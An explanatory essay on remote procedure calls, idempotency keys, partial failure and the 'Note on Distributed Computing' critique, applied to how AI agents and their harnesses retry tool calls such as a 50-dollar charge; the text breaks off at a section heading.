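# Remote calls that look local, and whether AI systems repeat their errors

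## What a remote procedure call hides, and how AI systems make calls

A remote procedure call (RPC) looks like an ordinary procedure call in a program's code, but another process carries it out, usually on another machine. A procedure is a named piece of a program that takes arguments, does its work and returns a result. Most programs consist largely of procedures that call one another, and RPC lets them do so across a network. The idea was in print by 1976. The best-known early version is a package that Birrell and Nelson built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and described in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* in 1984.

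AI agents now make calls too. An agent is a language model that acts through other software. It names a tool and some arguments, the software runs the tool, and the result comes back as text. The model's output has the same form whether the tool reads a file on the same machine or charges a credit card on another continent. Critics of RPC have argued since the 1980s that this kind of uniformity leads programmers into predictable errors, and the same worry now applies to models and the software that runs them.

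### One remote call, step by step

In a local call, the caller and the procedure share one machine and one memory. The processor saves the return address, jumps to the procedure, and jumps back when the procedure finishes. Birrell and Nelson's remote version needs more components, most of them hidden from the programmer. The central one is the stub, a stand-in procedure with the same name and arguments as the real one.

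1. The program calls the stub on its own machine. This is a perfectly ordinary local call.
2. The stub packs the name of the procedure and its arguments into network packets and passes them to a communications package, which sends them and resends any that go missing.
3. The calling process stops and waits.
4. On the other machine, a second stub unpacks the packets and makes another ordinary local call, this time to the real procedure.
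5. The result travels back the same way. The first stub unpacks it and returns it to the program, which carries on.

The programmer writes only the calling code and the procedure it calls. At Xerox, a program called Lupine generated both stubs from a list of procedure names and argument types. Birrell and Nelson observed that the program would still work if someone moved the calling code and the procedure onto one machine and removed the stubs. A call looks the same to its caller whether the work happens locally or remotely, a property called location transparency.

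Birrell and Nelson wanted remote calls to resemble local ones because, until then, only a small group of communication experts at Xerox could write programs that communicated over the network. They made this resemblance a design rule, and even put no time limit on remote calls, since local calls have none. They did not think the resemblance was complete. They expected RPC to remove the needless difficulties and leave the fundamental ones, which they listed as "timing, independent failure of components, and the coexistence of independent execution environments". The programmer still had to handle any machine or network failure that the package reported.

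Even on their own equipment, a bare exchange of packets over the faster network took at least 120 microseconds on average, while a simple local call took less than 10. Thurlow (2009), in *RPC*, the standard for the system that Sun Microsystems made popular, says remote procedures are one or more orders of magnitude slower than local ones. Programs also often pass a procedure the address of some data instead of the data itself, and an address on one machine means nothing on another. The usual workaround, according to course notes from Rutgers University, is to copy the whole structure across and then copy it back in case the procedure has changed it. These two problems mostly add delay, but a failure can cost a customer money.

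### Charging a customer 50 dollars

Suppose a shop's program calls a procedure named "charge", which runs on a payment company's server, with a customer's number and the sum of 50 dollars, but gets no reply. The charge is a side effect, which is a lasting change that a call makes outside the caller.

*Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, which Leach wrote for the payments company Stripe, distinguishes three possible failures. The connection may have failed before the request reached the server, so the customer has paid nothing. The server may have failed partway through the charge, leaving its status uncertain. Or the server may have completed the 50-dollar charge but lost the connection before it could report back, which is known as a lost acknowledgement. If the shop's program never managed to connect, it can safely try again. But once it has sent the request, it often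 gets only a broken connection or no reply, whichever failure occurred.

This is partial failure, in which one part of a distributed system fails while the others keep running and may not detect it. Local calls have no equivalent because a machine crash stops both the caller and the procedure, as the Rutgers University notes point out.

The doubt is harmless if the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. Setting a customer's name to a given value is idempotent, so the program can send the request again. Resending a request to charge 50 dollars could charge the customer twice, so for operations like that it matters a great deal which of three guarantees the system offers.

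| Guarantee | How often the procedure runs | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| At-least-once | Once or more | 50 dollars, or 100, or more |
| At-most-once | Never or once | Nothing, or 50 dollars |
| Exactly-once | Once | 50 dollars |

A system that resends a request until a reply arrives provides at-least-once execution, while one that recognises repeated requests and does not execute them again provides at-most-once execution. The shop wants exactly-once execution, which a local call provides. This is very hard to achieve remotely, because the caller cannot tell whether the request never arrived or the reply went missing.

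Sun's RPC leaves much of this to the caller. If the caller uses a transport that may drop packets and resends after each timeout, a reply shows that the procedure ran at least once, but the lack of a reply shows nothing. Over a reliable transport, a reply shows that the procedure ran exactly once. Thurlow states that without a reply, the caller still cannot assume that the procedure did not run. Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014), which covers a later version of the same system, describes at-least-once execution and calls for remote procedures to be idempotent. This does not help a caller that needs to charge a card, since a repeated call could charge it twice.

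The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the service executes at most one of the requests carrying the same key. Sun's protocol already had the basics of this mechanism. Every message carries a transaction number, used mainly to match replies to calls. A client may reuse the number when it resends a request, and a server may remember which numbers it has executed and skip repeats. Neither is required to do so, whereas a service that accepts idempotency keys guarantees that it will skip repeats.

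Leach describes what happens when the shop resends its charge with the same key. If the connection failed before the first request reached the server, the server has no record of the key and charges the customer. If the server failed midway, it continues from where it stopped, or starts again if its database undid the partial charge. If only the reply was lost, the server finds the key on file and returns the saved result without charging again. Because of the key, the shop's program can keep resending until it gets an answer, which makes sure that the customer is charged exactly once.

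Under version 1 of its interface, described in Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different arguments, which catches some mistakes. But Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and after that the same key starts a new request. The caller also has to keep the key, because if a program generates a new one for its second attempt, the server treats that attempt as a request for a second charge.

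### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot take an action, such as charging a customer, by itself. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The harness, the software around the model, executes the call and returns the result.

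The 50-dollar charge from the earlier example can also be made with a tool named "charge_customer". The sequence follows the five steps in OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, whose example tools include one that issues refunds.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with the tool definitions.
2. The model emits the name "charge_customer" and the arguments, a customer number and the amount 50, in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
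3. The harness parses this text and runs the function of that name, which contacts the payment company over the network.
4. The harness adds the function's result to the conversation, typically as a string, and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model answers the user or makes another call.

The tool definition does roughly the job of the list from which Lupine made its stubs, and the harness does the job of the stubs. One important difference is that Birrell and Nelson's calling process waits with its memory intact and resumes where it stopped, whereas the harness calls the model anew with the conversation so far. Anything the harness left out of that conversation is unavailable to the model. Anthropic states that its model receives the schema and the result, but never the code behind the tool.

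Location transparency takes almost no extra work here. The software library documented in OpenAI's *Tools* can wrap any Python function as a tool. Its sample code defines two functions, which stand in for a request to a weather service and for reading a file from disk. The library gives the model a name, description and schema for each, with no field for whether the call crosses a network. A developer can include that information in the description but doesn't have to.

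The model also receives failures as text. When a tool exceeds its time limit, the library by default sends the model a line such as "Tool 'slow_lookup' timed out after 2 seconds." That is enough for a lookup, but for a charge it leaves out the most important fact, whether the money moved. Developers can substitute their own message for failed calls, and the one in OpenAI's sample code reads "An internal server error occurred. Please try again later." Retrying is harmless there because the sample tool only fetches a user's profile, but the same message from a "charge_customer" tool could lead the model to charge the customer twice.

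Tool calls carry identifiers, but these are not idempotency keys. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the identifier belongs to one call and is used to match the result to it, much like the main use of Sun's transaction number. If the model tries again, it produces a new call with a new identifier, so the payment company can't tell from the identifier that the second call repeats the first.

The interface can also hide another model. Microsoft's *Agents as tools* shows an outer agent that passes the text "Book a flight to Paris" to a travel-booking agent and gets back "Booked Flight AF123, $450". To the outer agent, this looks like any other function call. The inner agent runs its own model and uses separate tools to search for flights and book them, but the outer agent does not receive its reasoning, tool calls or retries. If the inner agent booked two seats after a timeout and reported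 only one, nothing the outer agent received would indicate the second booking.

### Hidden from whom

The old complaint about RPC concerned the programmer who both wrote the call and had to decide what to do when it failed. An agent splits that role. A programmer writes the function behind "charge_customer", the model chooses to call it, and the harness may repeat the call after an error. Each may lack information that another has. The programmer who typed in the payment company's address knows that the call crosses a network, but the model may have no sign of it.

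The harness is the easiest of the three to overlook. LangChain's library for building agents includes a component that automatically retries failed tool calls, by default up to twice. The model gets an error message only when the attempts run out. The component has eight settings, including the number of retries and the delay between them, but none records whether a tool is safe to repeat. The programmer has to know this and restrict the component to suitable tools. Suppose the programmer does not, the tool sends no key, and the network loses the reply to each of three successful 50-dollar charges. The customer has then paid 150 dollars, and the model has received one report of failure. If the model reasonably tries once more, the total can reach 300 dollars. OpenAI has a comparable setting that adds automatic retries to calls on some external tools.

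Not every invisible retry is dangerous in this way. Pydantic's *Retries*, which documents another such library, lists eight layers at which an agent run can repeat something, five of them invisible to the model. Those five resend requests to the model or a substitute model but don't rerun tools, so they mostly add time and cost. One ordinary-looking configuration allows 18 network requests where a developer might expect three. These retries can still have side effects, since retrying a request that submits a batch of work can create a second batch.

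Another question is whether missing information is the problem at all. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests agents on six simulated services with different tool contracts. A tool contract specifies whether a call is safe to repeat, how to check its effects, and how soon those effects become visible. The billing service accepts an idempotency key with each charge, and its list of charges is always up to date, so a caller unsure whether a charge went through can do a read-back, a query to see whether the effect exists. The mail service accepts no key, cannot recall a message, and shows sent mail in its search only after 120 seconds. One of the social platforms accepts no key and has no way to list posts.

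A fact can exist and still be hidden from the party who needs it. Li attached to every tool a machine-readable record of its contract, which recovery code in the harness could read but the model could not. Whether a charge went through is another such fact, since the list of charges would show it. The solution in both cases is to disclose the fact to whichever party has to decide. Disclosure does not help when the service lacks a facility. The social platform does not accept a key, for example, and only a change to the service can fix that. Li's summary is that agents inherit the ambiguity of remote calls but not, by default, the remedies.

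Whether an AI system repeats the errors of RPC therefore depends on which party acted, what the interface hid from it, and whether it could have acted differently had it known. If an agent charges a customer twice when the billing service accepts idempotency keys and lists charges immediately, it seems to resemble the programmer in the old argument about RPC. The comparison may not hold for an agent that posts twice on a platform with no such keys and no list of posts, because even a caller who knew everything about the network except whether that request had succeeded would have to risk either posting twice or not posting at all.

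## The case against making remote calls look local

Birrell and Nelson built their package around procedure calls because programs in Mesa, the main programming language at their laboratory, already passed control and data mostly by calling procedures. They considered message passing, in which a program sends a message and separately collects the reply, but concluded that it would have left them with much the same problems. Lampson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Calls*, had a larger hope, that programmers could write applications "without concern for most of the problems" that come with a network if remote calls followed the same rules as ordinary ones.

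### What the Xerox package imitated and what it gave up

Birrell and Nelson put no time limit on remote calls, so they needed another way to detect a dead server. While the caller waits, their package sends small probe packets to the other machine, the first after slightly more than one round trip. The gaps between probes grow until, after about ten minutes, the package sends one every five minutes. The caller keeps waiting as long as the other machine acknowledges the probes, even if the procedure has entered an endless loop, just as it would in a local call.

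An exception is an error signal that interrupts a program's normal course. Mesa had elaborate rules for passing one from a procedure to its caller, and Birrell and Nelson's package reproduced them across the network. The package also added "call failed", an exception that no local call could raise. Birrell and Nelson described it as the main way their users would notice the difference between local and remote calls.

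If a call returned normally, the procedure had run exactly once, but if it ended in the "call failed" exception, the procedure had run once or not at all. The package did not report which had happened, or whether the server or the network was at fault. It used sequence numbers to detect and discard its own repeated packets, so those would not have charged a customer twice. But a programmer who caught the exception and called "charge" again would have made a new call with a new sequence number, and the customer could have paid twice, for a total of 100 dollars.

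Birrell and Nelson chose not to make separate machines appear to share memory. With a shared address space, a pointer (the memory address of a piece of data) from one machine would have worked on the others. They doubted that they could fit remote addresses into their languages without upheaval, or make them fast enough, and dropped the idea on what they called an intuition about its drawbacks. Programmers therefore had to avoid arguments that depended on shared memory, and Lupine, the stub generator, checked that they did. Birrell and Nelson describe no similar check that programmers handled "call failed" sensibly.

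They also measured what a remote call cost, timing 12,000 calls of each kind between two computers on a lightly loaded network.

| Procedure | Remote call (median, microseconds) | Same call made locally (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments or results | 1,097 | 9 |
| Ten arguments and ten results | 1,278 | 17 |
| An array of 100 words each way | 2,926 | 98 |
| An exception that ends the call | 3,467 | 196 |

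An empty remote call took about 120 times as long as an empty local one. With 100 words passed each way, the ratio fell to about 30, because local calls also slow down as their arguments grow. Transmission took only 131 of the empty remote call's 1,097 microseconds, so a faster network alone would not have made remote calls as fast as local ones.

Their evidence that making remote calls look local helped programmers was thin. They reported that all their users found the package convenient, but neither of the two main projects was yet in full-scale use.

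### Two programmers who leave the country

Objections to this approach are older than the package. Schantz (1975), in *A Commentary on Procedure Calling as a Network Protocol*, criticised a plan to link computers through procedure calls. He thought it "ill-advised" to blur the difference between a local call, which often took a single machine instruction, and an operation that involved a whole network. He also disliked having one program direct all the others, because a program whose procedures are merely called by another is badly placed to recover when something else breaks. A year later, the proposal that gave RPC its general form acknowledged that remote calls took more resources than local ones. It offered programmers convenience in exchange for "reasonable alertness to the possibilities of abuse", a phrase that Meiklejohn (2016) quotes in *Remote Procedure Call*, a history of the idea.

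The best-known early attack came from Andrew Tanenbaum and Robbert van Renesse in 1988. They proposed a test, which Meiklejohn reproduces. One programmer writes a main program and another writes the procedures it calls, both assuming that everything will run on one computer. After they have tested the code and left their jobs, management has to run the main program on one machine and each procedure on its own machine, using stubs that a tool generates. If RPC were truly transparent, the program would still work.

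Tanenbaum and van Renesse expected many problems with remote calls that look local. Suppose a procedure takes a pointer into the middle of a long list. The stub could copy the whole list, but that sends a lot of data over the network, and the copy has to sit at the same memory addresses as the original. Or the stub could pass only the pointer and fetch each item over the network when the procedure needs it. The compiler then has to treat remote pointers differently from local ones, so the call is no longer transparent. Another problem is that when a server needs input from another server, its own client has to wait and can do nothing else.

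In their example of a duplicated action, a server finishes an operation that is not idempotent and crashes one machine instruction later, before its stub can reply. The client's stub times out and sends the request again. If the server has restarted by then, it may carry out the operation a second time, although neither programmer wrote any code to retry it.

Birrell and Nelson's package prevents a double charge in this case. Each call carries an identifier that stops being valid when the server restarts, so the restarted server rejects the repeated request. The caller then gets "call failed" and has to decide what to do without knowing whether the operation ran. Depending on its design, an RPC system therefore either risks running the operation twice after such a crash or leaves the caller unsure whether it ran at all. Tanenbaum and van Renesse thought some doubt was unavoidable, since no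 protocol can guarantee that both sides know a call is over when the network may lose messages.

The test is harsh because nobody can revise the code. Real programmers can, and Tanenbaum and van Renesse accepted that changes would fix many of the problems but make remote calls less transparent. They therefore asked whether "a partially transparent mechanism is really better" than one designed for remote access from the start. They preferred a two-way connection over which programs send and receive messages without stopping to wait. But a thought experiment about two programmers cannot settle which design works better in practice.

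In *Re-Reading Tanenbaum's Critique of RPC 30 Years Later*, Day (2018) agreed that RPC was badly flawed but gave a different reason. A procedure makes sense only within a programming language, which has rules for passing arguments and for what the procedure can access, and it also needs support from an operating system. RPC had neither for programs spread over several machines. Day traced most of the critique's complaints to this gap, which he attributed to "a deep-seated fear among computer scientists of asynchrony" (events happening in no fixed order). If he is right, imitating local calls was a smaller mistake than doing so without the language and operating system support they need.

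Researchers continued to support RPC despite the critique. In an online post, *Have we learned anything in the last 20 years?*, Tanenbaum (1992) listed "RPC is a good idea to base your system on" among the statements he believed most researchers in the field accepted. Two people who replied complained that RPC was too slow.

### Four differences

In *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems argued that the difference in speed between local and remote calls had distracted people from more serious differences. They were criticizing a newer form of RPC built around objects, which combine data with the procedures that act on it. In systems such as CORBA, an industry standard, a program called an object's procedures in the same way whether the object was in the program's own memory or on another continent.

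Supporters of this approach imagined writing an application in three phases. Developers would first write it without considering where each object would run, then assign objects to machines to make the application fast enough. They would test it with broken networks and crashed machines only at the end, and strengthen the interfaces that needed it. This plan works only if an object's location doesn't affect whether the program is correct. Waldo and colleagues argued that it does, because local and remote calls differ in latency, memory access, partial failure and concurrency.

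Latency is the delay before a call returns. Waldo and colleagues estimated that remote calls took roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as local ones, compared with about 120 times on Birrell and Nelson's machines a decade earlier. If a developer ignores this gap and puts two objects that constantly call each other on different machines, the application will be slow. Waldo and colleagues conceded that faster hardware and better tools for placing objects might one day hide the difference, and that if latency were the only problem, reasonable people could disagree about whether to try.

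Differences in memory access are harder to hide because of pointers. Either the system must control every memory access or the programmer must know which accesses are remote. Full control is possible in principle, for instance in a language without raw pointers, but programmers would have to learn a new style. Waldo and colleagues saw the real danger in a system that is presented as uniform but does not enforce uniformity, because programmers who believe local and remote access are the same will probably use a pointer where it has no meaning. Making remote calls look local does not have to lead to this mistake. Remote calls at Xerox also looked local, but Lupine's check was meant to catch such uses of pointers.

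Partial failure makes remote calls different in kind from local ones. On a single machine, the operating system can detect a failure and report it. A network has no such common authority, and a caller cannot tell a broken link from a crashed machine at the other end. Waldo and colleagues concluded that the interface should report the cause of a failure where it can and, where it cannot, offer operations for getting back to a reasonable state.

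Concurrency means that several callers can act on one object at the same time, in an order that none of them controls. Programs with several threads (strands of work running at once on one machine) have a milder form of this problem, because the programmer can impose an order and the operating system helps enforce it. The *Note* shows with an example how concurrency makes partial failure worse. A program asks a naming service to remove a name, such as "printer", and repeats the request until it gets an answer. The first request succeeds, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. Meanwhile, another program registers a new printer under the same name. The first program then repeats its request and removes the new entry.

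Removing a name is idempotent when there is only one caller. If a second caller can act between the first attempt and a retry, the retry can destroy the second caller's work. Waldo and colleagues saw no way to make the retry loop completely safe unless the naming service offered an operation to lock the names.

"A Note on Distributed Computing" argues that partial failure and concurrency left designers with two ways to give all objects the same interface. They could design every object as if it were local, but then the program could not handle the additional failures a network introduces and would break when one occurred. Or they could design every object as if it were remote, but then even the simplest local call would need precautions against failures that could never happen to it. The second option would defeat the purpose of a single model, which was to make distributed programming as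 easy as local programming.

They thought the first two differences could be hidden but not these. When a pointer refers to data on another machine, a layer of software beneath the program can fetch the data. When a reply goes missing, the program needs information about what happened on the other machine, but neither it nor the layer beneath it can get that information while the link is down. They argue this informally, though formal results also show limits on what a caller can recover.

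A later article, *OO Distributed Programming Is Not Distributed OO Programming*, is more exact about how far a system can hide failures. The system can retry a call without the caller noticing if it can first undo whatever the failed attempt did, which is realistic for a database record but not for an email that somebody has already read. It can also keep copies of the object on several machines, so that one takes over when another fails. Neither technique works for every object and every failure, and when they do work, they usually add so much delay that the difference in latency between local and remote calls becomes obvious again.

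### A queue that ran jobs twice

Waldo and colleagues expected the objection that reliability depends on the quality of the components, so anyone who wants a more reliable system should keep the same interfaces and buy better components. They answered it with a story about an engineer and an imaginary queue. One application puts records of work into the queue, and another takes them out and does the work.

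An engineer's application keeps crashing because calls to the queue time out, so the engineer changes the program to repeat each call until it succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs now run two or more times. After an argument with the vendor, the engineer learns that some of the calls that timed out had succeeded, and every repeat added another record.

The engineer then demands that the queue discard duplicates, but the queue cannot recognise them because its records are plain values with nothing to distinguish one request from another. If the records were orders to charge a customer 50 dollars, two identical records could be one order sent twice or two separate orders, and it would be wrong to discard one of two separate orders. Attaching an identifier to each request, much like an idempotency key, would solve the problem. But the interface is a published standard, so neither the engineer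 nor the vendor can add one.

The engineer's only mistake is assuming that a call that timed out had done nothing. An interface that made the network obvious might have prevented it. After the vendor's explanation, the engineer understands the situation but still has no good option, because repeating a call could duplicate work and giving up could lose the job. A better queue behind the same interface would not have helped.

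### Hard and soft mounts

Waldo and colleagues examine only one real system at length: NFS, Sun's network file system. It lets a program use files on another machine through the same operations it uses for a local disk, such as open, read, write and close. Before NFS, an error from one of these operations meant something rare, like a full disk or a disk crash. With NFS, a server or network failure could also interrupt any read or write. The designers did not want to change an interface that existing programs relied on, so administrators had to choose between two ways of attaching, or "mounting", a remote file system.

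Under a soft mount, an operation that gets no answer eventually fails, and the program receives an error. Many programs did not handle this error and could easily corrupt the files they were using. Administrators tried adjusting the time limit and the number of retries, but this did not solve the problem. By 1994 they seldom used soft mounts, and then mostly for files that programs only read.

Under a hard mount, the program waits until the server comes back. This generally protects the files, but a single crash could freeze many workstations, including some that apparently had nothing to do with the server. Their users could rarely do anything but wait. Even so, hard mounts were almost universal, which suggests that most administrators preferred a frozen machine to a damaged file.

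Waldo and colleagues traced both problems to the interface, which dated from a time when part of a file system could not fail on its own. They also thought the interface limited how far NFS could grow. NFS worked for fairly small groups of machines in one place, where a human administrator could notice a failure and fix it. In their view, the administrator was doing the job of the central authority that a network lacks.

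### Whether hiding the network causes the errors

The *Note* makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that if an interface has no request identifiers, no locks and no way to find out what happened, even a caller who fully understands networks cannot use it safely after a lost reply. The second is that programmers who cannot see that a call is remote will forget that it is and make avoidable mistakes.

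The claim about interfaces is convincing. It follows almost directly from the queue example, and it doesn't matter that the queue is imaginary, because anyone can check the reasoning. NFS also supports the claim. The administrators who adjusted the time limits knew their files were on another machine, but they still had no setting that worked.

The claim about people has much weaker support. Waldo and colleagues wrote that a visible difference "will keep the programmer from forgetting the difference and making mistakes", but they did not test this. The engineer with the queue and the two programmers who leave the country are all fictional. The people whose programs failed under NFS did not mistake a remote file for a local one either, since many of them had written for local disks before NFS existed. NFS does show a related danger. Because the interface had not changed, people could run old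 programs under new conditions without anyone checking whether the programs could handle them.

The *Note*'s evidence for the claim is one real system, a few invented examples and an interpretation of history. It doesn't count the corrupted files or frozen machines in that system, and it reports no controlled test. Researchers could run one by giving two groups of programmers the same task and the same service, marking the remote calls for only one group, and counting the errors.

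According to Waldo and colleagues, enthusiasts return about every ten years with a scheme to make distributed programming resemble whatever style is fashionable: messages in the 1970s, procedure calls in the 1980s and objects in the 1990s. They say the share of applications that are distributed hardly grows each time. Even if this is accurate, it is evidence about how many people wrote such programs, not how many mistakes they made.

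Engineers at Sun also produced the fallacies of distributed computing, a list of eight false assumptions usually credited to Peter Deutsch. They include the assumptions that the network is reliable, that latency is zero and that there is only one administrator. The list usefully summarizes what experienced engineers had seen others assume, but it doesn't show how often people made these assumptions or whether interfaces that looked local had encouraged them.

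The *Note* also predicted that work on distributed objects that ignored these differences was "doomed to failure". That prediction has not held up especially well for remote calls in general. Waldo and colleagues themselves called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet produced, and Meiklejohn found in 2016 that RPC was still among the most widely used ways to write distributed programs. However, a popular system can still cause many errors.

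### Making the difference visible

Waldo and colleagues proposed keeping remote calls but having developers declare, when they define a kind of object, whether other programs will use it locally or remotely. A remote object's interface would include operations for recovering from failure, while a local one could stay simple. An object that needed both kinds of use would become two objects. The stubs could remain much as they were.

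They also accepted a middle ground for objects in separate address spaces that are guaranteed to be on the same machine. Calls between these objects are slower than ordinary calls and cannot share pointers, and concurrency still needs care. But one operating system manages both sides and can detect failures, which removes the worst uncertainty. Their argument is therefore mainly about calls between parts that can fail separately, which are only some of the calls between programs.

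Two of the four soon had a chance to apply these ideas. *A Distributed Object Model for the Java System* (Wollrath, Riggs and Waldo, 1996) presented Java RMI, which lets a Java program call objects in another running program. Wollrath and colleagues wanted remote calls to be "seamless" but also wanted the differences from local calls to be apparent, and these aims conflict. In Java RMI, a remote call looks like an ordinary one, but every remote method has to declare that it may raise a RemoteException. Java's compiler rejects a program that neither handles this exception nor explicitly passes it on. Java RMI also passes ordinary objects as copies, so a remote method cannot change the caller's originals.

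RMI's requirement that programmers handle the exception is a serious attempt to stop them from forgetting the network, but it is easy to defeat. In *Language Design for Distributed Objects*, Cook, Tilevich and colleagues (2009) noted that a programmer can satisfy the compiler with an empty handler that catches the exception and does nothing. A shop's program would then carry on as though the 50-dollar charge had gone through. The exception signals that something may have gone wrong on the network but gives the programmer no way to find out what. Cook and colleagues concluded that RMI hides the network in exactly the way the *Note* had criticised. They gave no figures for how often programmers leave the handler empty, so the RMI example doesn't show how much a visible warning helps.

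Cook and colleagues proposed letting programmers group several remote operations into a block that travels to the server in a single trip. If the network fails before the block arrives, none of the operations run. If it arrives, they all run unless one of them raises an error. Sending ten operations as a block means that only one reply can be lost instead of ten, but if it is lost, the caller still doesn't know whether the operations ran. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that many problems of partial failure remained.

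### Systems that kept transparency on purpose

Some later designers knew these arguments and still chose to hide where the work happens. Orleans, a framework from Microsoft Research, lets a program call an object without knowing which server holds it, and starts the object on another server if the first one crashes. But every call returns a promise, even when both objects are on the same server. A promise is a placeholder for a result that may arrive later or turn out to be an error. Orleans therefore hides the location but not the possibility of failure, and in effect treats all such objects as remote.

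Google's Service Weaver, released in 2023, comes closer to the three-phase plan that Waldo and colleagues rejected. Developers write an application as a single program and choose at deployment which components run on separate machines. Service Weaver also requires every method that another component can call to return an error value, whether or not the call crosses a network. The framework may automatically retry a call that fails in transit, unless the developer has marked the method as unsafe to retry. Retrying works well for a method that looks up a price, but if a developer forgets to mark one that charges a customer, the customer could pay twice.

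Both systems weaken the case against location transparency itself, because a caller doesn't need to know where an object is if the interface still shows that the call may fail. They don't weaken the argument against leaving interfaces unchanged, since their designers changed the interface and accepted, for these objects, some of the burden that Waldo and colleagues thought would put programmers off.

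Vinoski (2008), in *Convenience Over Correctness*, was less willing to compromise. He had promoted RPC himself until a few years earlier, but had come to think it survived mainly because developers found it easy. He argued that even this ease was partly illusory, because complicated data types rarely translate neatly between programming languages. He preferred explicit messages, as in Erlang, where sending a message looks nothing like a function call and the code that receives a reply can easily handle a timeout. His article is an opinion column and has no measurements of programmers' errors either.

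Its most useful addition is about information that an ordinary call leaves out. Large systems save time by keeping copies of earlier results, but nothing in a remote procedure call (RPC) indicates whether a result is safe to keep or for how long. Local callers don't need this information, so a call modelled on theirs has no place for it. HTTP, the protocol of the web, does. Vinoski noted that HTTP also specifies which request types are idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has the same intended effect as sending it once. This helps a caller that has lost a reply, because it can safely repeat a PUT request, which replaces a stored item, but has no such assurance for a POST request. HTTP is as uniform as RPC, with the same few request types for every server, but an RPC caller cannot tell from the form of a call that repeating "set_name" is safe and repeating "charge" may not be.

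## What a caller can know after a timeout

The form of an HTTP request can show that repeating it is safe, but not whether the first attempt worked. When the shop's request to charge 50 dollars times out, the timeout shows only that no reply arrived before the shop's program stopped waiting. Helland (2012), in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, divided a request into three stages. Before sending it, the caller can be confident that nobody has done the work. Once an answer arrives, the caller knows the result. A timeout leaves the caller in the stage between these, when the work may be about to happen, may already have happened or may never happen.

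### Three causes of one timeout

When a request to the payment company times out, the shop's program gets the same error whether the network lost the request, the network delivered the request but lost the reply, or the request is still waiting in a queue. In the third case, called a late commit, the payment company charges the customer after the shop has stopped waiting.

A longer time limit lets the caller receive more slow replies, but a lost reply never arrives. When developers want no limit, Helland typically suggests 30 years. When they tell him to be reasonable, he asks why 30 years is silly and infinity is not.

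An acknowledgement from the network also doesn't show whether a request was carried out. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, argued that some functions work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at both ends of a connection, so the network cannot supply them by itself. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent an acknowledgement to the sender whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to applications, because the receiving machine could still fail before acting on the message. The sender needed a reply from the receiving application saying whether it had acted. Helland adds that the receiver may have passed the work on to somebody else. He compares the acknowledgement to learning that a parcel of chocolates for your grandmother has reached Memphis, which doesn't mean that she will get it.

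The application's own reply can also be lost. The caller can acknowledge it, but that acknowledgment can be lost too, so the sender of the last message cannot know whether it arrived.

Saltzer and colleagues also described a real case of programmers trusting a network too much. One network at MIT checked each packet for errors on every hop between gateways, so application programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, which their owners had to compare with old printouts by hand. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns damaged data rather than repeated actions, but the programmers made the kind of mistake that Waldo and colleagues illustrated only with invented characters.

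### An empty read-back at 20 seconds

The natural remedy is for the shop's program to check the customer's list of charges and resend the request only if the charge is missing. This works if the network lost the request or the reply, provided the list is up to date. It can fail if the request is still on its way.

Suppose the payment company doesn't accept idempotency keys, its list of charges is always current, and the shop's program times out after ten seconds.

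| Seconds after sending | What the shop's program does and learns | If the request was lost | If the request was delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the charge | Nothing arrives | The request waits in a queue |
| 10 | Times out | No charge | No charge yet |
| 20 | Reads the list and finds it empty | No charge | No charge yet |
| 21 | Sends the charge again and gets a success reply | Customer has paid 50 dollars | Customer has paid 50 dollars |
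| 90 | Has already moved on | Customer has paid 50 dollars | The original goes through, and the customer has paid 100 dollars |

The program takes the same actions and receives the same information in both cases. The read-back correctly showed no charge at 20 seconds. But the program needed to determine whether there would be a charge later, which a list of past charges cannot show.

Many lists are not updated immediately. If new charges took two minutes to appear, the read-back at 20 seconds would show no charge, even if the first charge had gone through immediately and only the reply was lost.

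### Why checking alone is not enough

Li turned this example into a general proof about a non-idempotent operation on a service that accepts no keys. Li calls two hidden outcomes observation-equivalent if each response is as likely under one as under the other, and if every read returns the same result under both until the effect becomes visible. A lost request and a late commit are equivalent in this sense.

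The caller's policy can be any rule that chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. Li's first proposition is that if the policy always completes the task within some time T after the timeout when the original request was lost, it always creates a duplicate when the original request is instead delayed for long enough.

1. If the original was lost, only a second request can complete the task, so the policy must send one within time T.
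2. Now suppose that the original will take effect, but only after time T has passed. Until then, every read returns what it would have returned if the original had been lost.
3. The policy acts only on what the caller observes, so it sends the second request in this case too.
4. The original then takes effect as well, and the customer pays twice.

Li states the result for delays longer than T plus the lag of the read-back. The proof needs only a delay longer than T, because a lag hides the original for longer. In the example, T is 11 seconds, from the timeout at 10 seconds to the retry at 21, and the original arrived 80 seconds after the timeout. A policy that waits longer before retrying has a larger T, but a long enough delay still defeats it.

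The proof applies however clever the policy is, from a ten-line script to the best model available, because there is no evidence at the moment of decision that could distinguish the two cases.

The proof leaves some options open. A caller can leave the task unfinished and report the charge as uncertain or pass it to a person, but if the request was lost, the charge may never be made. A service can offer a query that distinguishes a pending request from one that has failed for good, which an ordinary read-back does not do. Or the service can guarantee that no request takes effect after a certain time. The caller then waits until that time has passed, allows for any lag in the list, and reads the list once. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

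*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether a call took effect before retrying it. The paper recommends combining the wrapper with keys and concedes that "a small window" for duplicates remains without them. Li's result suggests that the window may be larger than this implies, because it stays open for as long as the slowest request can remain in transit.

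### How much waiting helps

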